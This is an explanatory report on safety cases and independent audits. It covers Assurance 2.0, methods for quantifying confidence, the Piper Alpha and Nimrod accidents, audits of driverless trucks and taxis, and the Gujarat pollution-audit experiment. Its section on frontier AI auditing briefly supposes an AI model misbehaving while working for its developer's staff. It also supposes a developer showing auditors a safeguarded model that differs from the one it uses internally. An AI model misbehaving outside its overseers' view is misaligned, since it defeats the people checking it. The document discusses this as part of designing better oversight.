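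In Wagner and Carlan's framework, the top claim is that the system is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain. The company supports this claim by arguing that it is a responsible organisation, that it designed and tested the system rigorously, and that it deals properly with hazards that appear in service. A new fleet has driven too few miles to prove its crash rate, so the company has to rely on these arguments to justify starting the service. An outsider can check test reports more easily than a company's safety culture, yet Wagner and Carlan treat that culture as a reason to trust the rest of the case.

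### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced a stricter approach. Most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the evidence supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Assurance 2.0 requires each step of reasoning to be deductive, so that if the subclaims and the side-claim are true, the claim above them must be true as well. They argue that a step that falls short of this is missing something, and that the gap may hide a danger.

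The taxi company's division of its allowance passes this test because its last category, "everything else", covers any injury crash that the other three don't. But the company then has to show that "everything else" causes no more than 0.2 injury crashes per million miles, and it's hard to find evidence about dangers that nobody has identified.

Bloomfield and Rushby also consider a case finished only when its developers have looked for credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that would change the decision. They call such a case *indefeasible*. Developers can leave some doubts unresolved if they justify doing so. For example, they might accept ten minor warnings from a program that checks software for errors, but not a hundred, because small risks add up.

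Defeaters appear in the diagram next to the claims they challenge. Once a reviewer writes "all the runs took place on a dry road" beside the claim about braking, that claim and every claim above it, including the top one, count as unsupported. The braking claim does not count as false, because dry-road tests do not show that the taxis are dangerous in the rain. If the developer confirms the problem, it has to change the case or the system, unless the risk is small enough to accept. If it refutes the defeater, the claims regain their support. The refuted defeater can stay in the diagram so that an assessor with the same worry finds an answer.

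A *counter-case* argues for the opposite of a claim. In a related method, eliminative argumentation, engineers start with the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason to believe that. The underlying idea goes back to Francis Bacon in 1620. Engineers have used the method on the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

Suppose the taxi company asks a second team to argue that the fleet will cause more than 2 injury crashes per million miles. The team might start with the new speed rule. Taxis that slow down beside every parked van are more likely to be hit from behind, and the company set its allowance of 1.2 for collisions with other vehicles before it wrote the rule. The risk is plausible, since most of the crashes and incidents that Uber's test cars had before Tempe involved another vehicle hitting them. Reviewers who examined only the pedestrian claim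 would probably miss the problem, because the rule does make pedestrians safer.

Bloomfield and Rushby also explain how to judge the weight of evidence. One of the measures they discuss, by the statistician I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence *E* would be if the claim *C* were true with how likely it would be if *C* were false:

weight = log [ P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) ]

Suppose the claim is that the taxis brake in time for both adults and children, and the only realistic way it could be false is that they brake in time only for adults. The 400 runs with an adult dummy would then have come out the same either way. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the runs carry no weight on this question. Another 4,000 runs with the same dummy would not help, but a few dozen with a child-sized one might. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby recommend collecting different kinds of evidence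 instead of more of the same.

Bloomfield and Rushby's standard is harder to meet for driverless taxis than for the systems they mainly had in mind, such as flight controls and nuclear plants. They say that confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works and what its hazards are, and they discuss AI separately. Nobody understands a learned pedestrian detector that well or can list everything that may happen on a street. To support the side-claim that engineers have found all the hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest evidence that the engineers diligently applied a well-accepted method of analysis. This is a sensible requirement, but competent people can look carefully and still miss hazards.

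The outcome also depends on someone raising objections. The software tool for Assurance 2.0 can check whether the parts of an argument connect properly, but not whether the reasoning is good. It treats every step as sound until a person attaches an objection, called a defeater, so a step that nobody has examined looks the same as one that has passed a rigorous review.

### Calculating confidence

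A regulator reviewing a long safety case might want a single figure for how confident to be in its top claim, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of these proposals. They first tried to reproduce each proposal's worked example. Then they changed the example, keeping the original weights and formulas where they could, to see whether the results still made sense.

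They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. For two of the others, the papers contained no example that they could reproduce, and for the third, the example was unsuitable for this kind of test. Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all twelve had failed, which overstates the finding.

In one proposal, Ayoub and three colleagues use a theory of evidence to score separately how far the evidence supports a claim and how much uncertainty remains. Graydon and Holloway extended the proposal's example to 21 hazards, then replaced good evidence about one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested it was not under control. Finally, they described 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it.

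| Version of the example | Support for "safe" | Uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.099 | Acceptable |
| Bad evidence for one hazard | 0.765 | 0.096 | Acceptable |
| The same, with 19 hazards described as one | 0.079 | 0.868 | Unacceptable |

The good evidence about 20 hazards almost completely hid the bad evidence about the other one. If that hazard were children stepping out from behind parked vans, the taxi company could get a reassuring figure even though its own tests showed that the taxis would hit the children. Changing only how engineers described the hazards also moved the result from acceptable to unacceptable.

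Another proposal, by Zhao and colleagues, produced 89% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence in the list to 0.1%, the confidence in safety fell only to 86%, which is too high for an assessor who thinks the list is almost certainly incomplete.

The proposals also came with little evidence that they worked. For most, researchers offered only an example with a plausible answer. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students, and another asked 21 safety experts for their opinion after a presentation. Graydon and Holloway conclude that there is no good reason yet to rely on these methods when deciding whether to put a critical system into service, though they don't rule out that confidence could be calculated. They also worry that people may trust a figure more than a verbal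 judgement that rests on equally weak evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such methods rely on one calculation both to measure how strongly a claim is supported and to show that the argument makes sense, which is a question of logic, not probability. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors may calculate confidence in an argument only after they have decided that it is sound. This deals well with the hidden bad evidence, because a test showing that the taxis hit children would be a confirmed defeater, and the case would fail before anyone calculated confidence.

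The reply deals less well with how engineers describe hazards. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 formulas, confidence in a claim is the product of the confidence in everything that supports it. Assessors who are 99% confident about a single hazard get 0.99, but if they divide it into 19 hazards and are 99% confident about each, they get 0.99^19, or about 0.83.

Removing evidence can also raise the figure, because it leaves fewer numbers below 1 to multiply. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this, but answer that an argument missing a necessary part is no longer sound, so assessors would have to repair it first. They also say the figures mean little in absolute terms and are mainly useful for comparing arguments about the same system. A regulator therefore could not read 0.83 as an 83% chance that the taxis will meet their target.

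In August 2025 they added a note withdrawing their general recommendation of this formula and of a more cautious alternative. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) calls their replacement simple, systematic and sound. The replacement accounts for how subclaims support the claim above them, including whether they are independent of each other. This addresses a weakness of simple multiplication, but a better formula still needs the kind of testing that Graydon and Holloway found missing.

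Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for a method of calculating confidence in a safety argument. Different people who apply the method to the same argument should get similar figures, and so should people who write different but acceptable arguments for the same system. Systems with higher calculated confidence should later have fewer accidents. Researchers could try the first two tests with volunteers and sample arguments. The third is much harder, because accidents are rare and companies generally keep their safety arguments confidential.

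## Do safety cases make systems safer?

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, and Britain now requires them for offshore platforms, railways and military aircraft. Accident records support only modest conclusions about whether they work, because the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare, and governments and companies usually changed other things when they introduced safety cases.

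### The North Sea after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation. Peter Wilkinson helped develop the new system at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, he explains that officials could not write rules fast enough to keep up with new technology, and that fixed rules alone would have held back innovation, including in safety. Installations also range from drilling rigs to floating production vessels, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. Cullen still wanted some fixed rules, and Britain uses them alongside safety cases.

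A rule can also be wrong for a particular platform. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, describes a fire-water regulation that seemed sensible but was counter-productive, because concentrating the water where it mattered would have been much more effective. Zotov also says that the North Sea's recurring major accidents have stopped since safety cases were introduced. Even if that is right, it could be partly luck. If a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha used to happen once every 20 years on average (an invented figure) and nothing had changed, the chance of 30 years without one would be e^(−30/20), or about 22%.

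Oil and gas leaks are much more common than disasters, and some could cause one, so they are easier to learn from. But the reports in HSE's *Hydrocarbon releases system* begin only on 1 October 1992, more than four years after Piper Alpha and around the time safety cases were introduced, so nobody can use them to compare leaks before and after that change.

The number of leaks has fallen a lot since then. Companies reported 241 in the year to March 2002, 29 fewer than the year before, according to Wired-Gov's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2* (2003). They reported 67 in 2025, according to *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) from OEUK, the industry's trade body. Reporting rules changed in between, and 11 of the 67 leaks counted only under newer European rules. The decline seems to have levelled off. Without leaks of that kind, the totals for 2022 to 2025 are 51, 62, 62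 and 56, using the earlier figures in OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats Q4 2023* (2024). OEUK lists two leaks in the most severe class in 2022 and none in the next three years.

It's hard to say how much of this fall is due to safety cases. Much of it happened a decade or more after they became compulsory. *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008*, an HSE report, explains that HSE also set targets for cutting the more serious leaks from their 2001/02 level. When those leaks fell from 85 to 73 in 2010–11, HSE's head of offshore safety credited an industry campaign called Step Change, according to Envirotech Online's *Threat to water quality from oil and gas leaks falls*. The North Sea also produces far less oil and gas than it did in 2001, so there is less to leak. But the platforms are older and their operators have looked for ways to cut costs, both of which could cause more leaks.

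The evidence that safety cases made companies look for hazards is better. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultants Vectra, which found good support for the view that the regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before. Opinions were mixed on whether safety culture improved, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, though, so its findings are mostly about what people in the industry believed.

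### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay and ignited on a hot duct. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the pipes were at about 400 degrees and that the bay had no fire suppression system. The manufacturers created the danger in stages, by fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

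The Nimrod had a safety case. It took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Three organisations worked on it, and each had a chance to deal with the fire risk from the duct, which the safety case listed as Hazard H73:

| Organisation | Task | What it did |
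|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Identify and assess the hazards | Left 40% of hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", H73 among them, and did not tell its customer how many |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team | Manage the work and deal with the remaining hazards | Did not read the reports carefully, approved them, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable" |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Give independent advice | Approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports |

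Haddon-Cave says the safety case missed the key dangers, but the engineers had recorded this hazard. They failed to assess it properly, and others still approved the case. Under Assurance 2.0, the open hazard would count as an unresolved defeater, leaving the claim that the aircraft was safe unsupported.

Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft were ageing and the RAF had flown them more heavily from the late 1990s, including over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thinks the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

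The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod at RAF Kinloss had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. Haddon-Cave found similar problems across military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. They set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be.

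Cullen had heard many of the same complaints about railway safety cases when he investigated the crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. One inspector told him that using outside consultants to write the safety cases was "completely ineffective".

Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the ministry keep them, with these changes:

- The armed forces and their regulator should write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.
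- Each type of aircraft should have one short, readable document, backed by a single register of risks, that staff keep up to date throughout its life.
- The ministry should call them "Risk Cases", as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety.

Sujan et al. (2016) reached a similar view after reviewing practice in six British industries. They suggest that hospitals should use safety cases to set out their risks rather than to prove to a regulator that those risks are acceptable.

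British regulators have kept safety cases and now warn about these failures. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, its safety case manual for military aircraft, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on Nimrod. ONR, the nuclear regulator, lists the Nimrod review's criticisms in its guide for inspectors. These warnings are useful, but they are not evidence that later safety cases are better.

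Haddon-Cave concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. This is plausible, because hazard H73 was already on the list. But a competent engineer working through an ordinary list of hazards might also have prevented it, so the accident is stronger evidence for careful analysis and honest review than for safety cases in particular.

### Leveson's criticisms and Wilkinson's reply

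Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, draws a harsher lesson from Nimrod. In a statement published by the MIT Energy Initiative, she describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. She says Haddon-Cave's accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. She is partly right. He lists the outsourced safety case among seven factors behind the loss and says such documents gave people a false sense of security. But he was criticising how people had used safety cases, and he thought a good one would have saved the aircraft.

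Leveson makes a broader argument against safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the paper to which Wilkinson was replying. She summarised it in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Her main psychological objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so, and Leveson says reviewers have the same bias. Wilkinson accepts this but answers that British and Australian regulators challenge safety cases rigorously. The defeaters and counter-cases in Assurance 2.0 are meant to address the bias. Neither remedy does much if the reviewers, like QinetiQ's, do not read the reports.

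Leveson doubts that most countries could provide enough good reviewers, because reviewers would have to understand every kind of argument a company might submit while earning a government salary. By her figures, Norway had about 100 highly trained staff overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or one for every 58. She predicts that safety cases in the United States would lead to no adequate oversight at all. Wilkinson disagrees about whether safety cases are worthwhile, but he also thinks they need an effective regulator and complains that her paper gives this too little attention. If they are right about this, a government that requires safety cases without paying for people to challenge them should not expect much benefit.

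Leveson and Wilkinson also disagree about what companies want. Leveson says that some American firms favour safety cases because they hope to avoid strict procedures and write whatever they like. Wilkinson replies that complying with the British rules was neither cheap nor easy, and that Cullen recommended safety cases because he thought they would work. Both could be right, since a company might welcome a safety case in a country where nobody will read it closely.

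Leveson and Wilkinson disagree most sharply about accident rates. In her 2011 paper, Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gives no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. However, the data he cites begin only in the late 1990s, so they cannot show what happened when safety cases were introduced.

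Even if offshore oil has more accidents than other industries, this would not show that safety cases are to blame. Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, and Britain required safety cases there because of the Piper Alpha disaster. Dangerous industries may therefore be more likely to have safety cases. Leveson herself similarly warns against attributing differences in countries' accident rates to how they regulate safety.

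The same caution applies to her favourable examples. She points out that civil aviation has one of the best safety records and relies on prescriptive rules, which tell companies what to do. But airlines have had decades to learn which rules work, and she says they also understand that their profits depend on safety.

Leveson's better example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, because the navy's record changed after the programme began. She says the navy lost a submarine every two or three years on average before 1963 and none in the 48 years after it introduced SUBSAFE. Her count omits the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 but had not been certified under SUBSAFE. At the old rate, the navy would have lost about 16 to 24 submarines over that period, so luck can't explain the improvement. Other changes in the navy may have contributed, but the record shows that an organisation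 can become very safe without safety cases.

The example of nuclear submarines does not show that prescriptive regulation would work elsewhere. Wilkinson argues that prescription is possible for submarines because a single organisation runs a few similar classes of them, whereas many companies operate very different offshore installations. Leveson recommends prescriptive regulation "based on historical precedent", but driverless cars have little precedent. A regulator could require working brakes and set a maximum stopping distance, but would find it harder to write rules for everything a car might meet on a city street.

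### What engineers and researchers have found

People who work with safety cases tend to find them useful. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with nine people who worked on cars, railways, medical devices and aircraft, including two who assess systems for a US federal agency. Seven said a safety case's clear structure helps developers and assessors communicate. Three said writing a safety case makes a team think more rigorously, and one of them described noticing an assumption and asking, "do we have evidence that it is true?"

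They also complained that large safety cases are hard to navigate and that engineers struggle to keep them up to date as software changes. Some worried that a manufacturer free to choose its own argument could leave things out. Cheng and colleagues had invited 45 people through personal contacts and safety conferences, and those who accepted may well have been more enthusiastic than most. The participants' views fit Vectra's finding that companies benefited from examining their own operations, but they don't measure safety.

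If safety cases help mainly by making people think about their system, most of the benefit goes to whoever does that thinking, and a company that pays consultants to write one gets little of it. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins raise a related worry about automation. The manual work of writing a safety case, which researchers often treat as a weakness, may be what makes engineers understand their system, so software that writes the argument for them could remove the benefit.

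Habli and colleagues work at the University of York, where much of the research on safety cases began, and Hawkins also helped write York's SACE guidance. They still conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, and warn that the field risks "a crisis of legitimacy". They consider reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully to be little more than detailed anecdotes. They add that hardly anyone has shown that other safety activities work either, so a fairer question is whether money spent on a safety case would prevent more harm if spent on something else.

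NASA has funded some of the most direct work on the question. In *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases, and reviewed ways of evaluating them. In 2017 they published a second report on what it would mean for assurance cases to "work". Habli and colleagues say that the second report relied entirely on published literature and interviews, and that the literature contained very little systematic testing. The report collected seven testable claims, rather than findings, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, make responsibilities clearer and offer an efficient route to certification.

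They are also too broad to test. In *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, Graydon (2020) broke them into narrower hypotheses that a certain form of argument gives a certain person more of some benefit than an alternative would. One might be that a diagram helps an assessor find missing evidence more quickly than a written report does. Habli and colleagues consider this progress, but object that the hypotheses leave out what kind of system the engineers are building and the conditions in which they work. They also want researchers to explain how a safety case is supposed to change what engineers do, and to compare that explanation with rival ones, including the possibility that safety cases do only harm.

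### The missing study

Habli and colleagues outline a possible study comparing three ways of assuring aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed log showing that every risk is low or tolerable, and the documents required by DO-178C, the standard for such software. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to assess engineers' understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation.

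Two of their hypotheses are that a more rigorous argument might make almost no difference for the wheel-brake software of a conventional airliner, but might reduce safety events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport. If both are right, the record of older industries could understate how much safety cases help with autonomous systems, where engineers have less experience.

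A company is unlikely to pay to assure the same aircraft three times just to compare methods. Researchers could compare companies that already use different methods, but those companies would also differ in their aircraft, staff and attitude to safety. Forcing them all to work the same way would reduce these differences but make the results less relevant to real projects. Companies also keep their safety cases confidential, and this kind of research gets little funding. Habli and colleagues therefore recommend starting with case studies that each follow one project closely.

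The problem is much worse when accidents are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform without a safety case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and that a safety case halves it. Researchers would have to follow 100 platforms with safety cases and 100 without for about 470 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If they counted leaks instead, and platforms without safety cases averaged one a year, they would need only about six months to detect a halving. The lack of leak records from before 1992 is therefore a serious loss, although fewer leaks would not guarantee fewer disasters.

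Experiments on the documents are more practical. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation engineers use affects how they structure their argument. A different experiment could test Leveson's claim that reviewers share the authors' bias. Researchers would plant a known mistake in a set of documents, such as a claim about children that relies on tests with an adult-sized dummy. Half the reviewers would get the test reports with a safety case, and the other half would get the same reports with only a list of hazards. If 50% of one group and 70% of the other would normally find the mistake, the experiment would need about 90 reviewers in each group to detect the difference reliably. Recruiting that many may be hard, since Cheng and colleagues found nine volunteers for a study that asked only for an interview of up to an hour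 and a short survey.

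## How do third-party audits work, and do they find what is wrong?

The outside check on the Nimrod's safety case failed because QinetiQ approved the work without reading the manufacturer's reports. A careless audit can end in the same certificate as a careful one, so a certificate's value depends on how the auditor did the work and what the auditor stood to lose by finding fault.

### What gives an audit its value

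The company with 100 driverless taxis could hire an auditor to examine the taxis, for example by sending them past a child-sized dummy. The auditor could instead examine how the company works, such as whether engineers always repeat their tests after retraining the software. Or the auditor could examine the safety case, and check whether tests with a dummy support a claim about children. The results of these audits can differ, because engineers may repeat every test as the procedure requires and still have taxis that brake too late. But a passenger who reads "independently audited" on the door will probably assume the taxi is safe.

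The auditor also needs criteria. Some leave little room for argument, such as a rule that taxis must stop within 7 metres from 15 mph on a dry road. But safety cases depend on many judgements that are much easier to dispute, such as whether the company looked hard enough for hazards. Vague criteria let a lenient auditor pass almost anything, but precise criteria can miss problems that the people writing them did not think of.

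Access limits what an auditor can find. An auditor who reads only the documents the company provides can check whether they are consistent, but needs the original test logs to check whether they are true, and perhaps private interviews with staff who know about tests the company left out.

Auditors rarely have time to examine everything, so they take a sample. Suppose a safety case contains 1,000 claims and 10 of them rest on bad evidence. An auditor who checks 50 at random has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of them, and would have to check about 260 for a 95% chance. If only one claim is bad, checking 50 gives a 5% chance of finding it. Auditors can improve these odds by concentrating on claims where a mistake could kill someone. But no sample of the claims will reveal a hazard that the safety case leaves out.

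An auditor must be competent enough to recognise a problem and independent enough to report it. Auditing a driverless taxi may require a team that understands machine learning, brakes and pedestrian behaviour. Independence is difficult because companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient rival.

Somebody also has to act on the audit's findings. If only the company's managers read a critical report, they may fix the fault or ignore it. If a regulator with the power to suspend the service reads it, the company has more reason to fix the fault, but also more reason to look for an auditor who won't find it.

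### Audits of driverless trucks and taxis

In June 2026 Edge Case, the firm behind Wagner and Carlan's safety case framework, announced that it had spent three months reviewing the safety case for Aurora's driverless trucks. It found the case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

| Feature of the audit | Edge Case's review of Aurora |
|---|---|
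| Criteria | UL 4600, ISO 26262, NHTSA's safety elements, and best practice from AVSC, an industry consortium |
| Object | The structure of the whole safety case, and some of its claims |
| Access | "Broad access" to Aurora's systems and teams, according to Edge Case |
| Sample | Edge Case chose it, but did not announce its size |
| Competence | Edge Case specialises in the safety of autonomous systems |
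| Selection and payment | Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board |
| Who sees the result | The public got a press release with the verdict |
| What follows a failure | Neither company announced any consequence |

It is reassuring that Edge Case picked the sample itself, so Aurora could not offer only its best evidence, and that outsiders can look up the main standards. But Edge Case said it had confirmed that Aurora's safety claims are "backed by hard facts", which a sample can establish only for the claims in it.

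The verdict also doesn't establish that the safety case's top claim is true. A safety case could have a clear structure, follow best practice and be up to date even if that claim were false. Edge Case went further and said the review emphasised the system's "readiness for America's highways", but it announced no crash rates, test results or other figures that would let a reader judge that readiness.

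Edge Case disclosed that one of its directors, Chris Urmson, is the chief executive of its client Aurora, and said that he does not select projects or influence reports. Those limits address direct interference, but knowing that their client's chief executive helps govern their employer could still influence reviewers. There is no sign that they softened their findings, but it is hard to call Edge Case fully independent of Aurora.

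The announcement also mentions no weaknesses, although three months of work on a large safety case would probably turn up a few. Aurora may have corrected them during the review, which would be a real benefit, or the two companies may have left them out. One of the two contacts on the release is an Aurora press officer. The trade report *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* repeated the verdict and added no findings. It also relayed the companies' claim that this was one of the first independent reviews of an entire safety case, rather than of individual technologies or test results.

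Edge Case has a similar arrangement with Torc, another developer of driverless trucks. Torc (2025) announced that Edge Case would assess its safety case independently, and that the two would work together to align it with AVSC's best practice and Edge Case's own framework. Such advice may well improve a safety case, but an assessor who has helped shape an argument will find it harder to say it is wrong.

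Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, the inspection company that had reviewed Motional, to audit its safety case programme and its remote assistance (Waymo, 2025). For the safety case programme, TÜV SÜD read the policies on how staff write claims, find evidence and manage the process, and interviewed employees to check that they followed these policies. It concluded that the programme met AVSC's guidance on assessing safety cases and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance. Waymo does not report that TÜV SÜD judged whether the safety case's argument was right or whether the cars were safe enough. The Motional review seems to have examined the product more closely, since it covered designs and test results.

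TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance by reviewing training and watching the work for several days, and found that it followed the consortium's best practice. About two months after Waymo announced this, one of its agents wrongly told a car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. One mistake does not show that the audit was wrong. But TÜV SÜD checked training and procedures, while the safety of children at a bus stop depends on how often agents give wrong answers, and Waymo reported no figure for that.

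### Grading the audits of AI companies

A reader who sees only "independently audited" cannot tell these reviews apart. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose to solve this for developers of frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Auditors would state how much confidence their work justifies, using four AI Assurance Levels:

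| Level | What the audit provides | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, which still relies heavily on information from the company | A starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
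| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A developer could give auditors a model with strong safeguards while its own staff use a version without them. An auditor at the lowest level might accept the company's word that the two are the same, while one at the highest level would have to be able to detect the difference. Brundage and colleagues want research and pilot projects to make that possible.

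Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole company, because a model can cause harm before its public release, for instance if someone steals it or it misbehaves while working for the developer's own staff. Auditors would test the model and also examine information security and how managers make safety decisions. They might need to see the model's internals, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power, and its governance records. Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret, so the researchers suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

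An audit of an AI system can go out of date within days or weeks. Each finding would therefore come with the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically if one stopped being true. For example, if an auditor found that an AI agent could not send emails, the finding would lapse as soon as the developer connected the agent to an email account. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, return after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically.

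To make auditors more independent, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. At present, developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. Several of the listed authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, so they have an interest in more auditing, though they may also know best what is wrong with it.

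This proposal and the one by Falco and colleagues both borrow from financial auditing. Falco and colleagues point out that after American accountants agreed on common principles in 1973, the regulator made them compulsory for listed companies in less than 18 months. They say people now trust audited accounts except in cases of fraud, such as Enron. This is a large exception, because investors need an auditor most when there is fraud. After Enron, Congress created a non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. But companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, and a trial in India was the first proper experiment to test what happens when they don't.

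### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke.

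The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed qualified staff and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. A plant that failed an audit or did not submit one could be closed.

Even so, the regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

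The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
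- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered repeat checks at a sample of these plants, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. They could then compare what auditors reported with what the plants actually emitted under both systems.

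Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust in boiler smoke. The repeat checks found that only 41% did. The false readings had a pattern, too. Auditors tended to report a figure just below the limit, which made the plant legal without making it look suspiciously clean:

| System | Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Repeat checks in the same range |
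|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system were false reports of compliance. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the dust figures show.

Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the reform than under the old system. They clearly knew how to measure pollution, but had no reason to do it honestly under the old system.

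Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers took their own pollution measurements at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of the difference. When the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, the estimated reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations.

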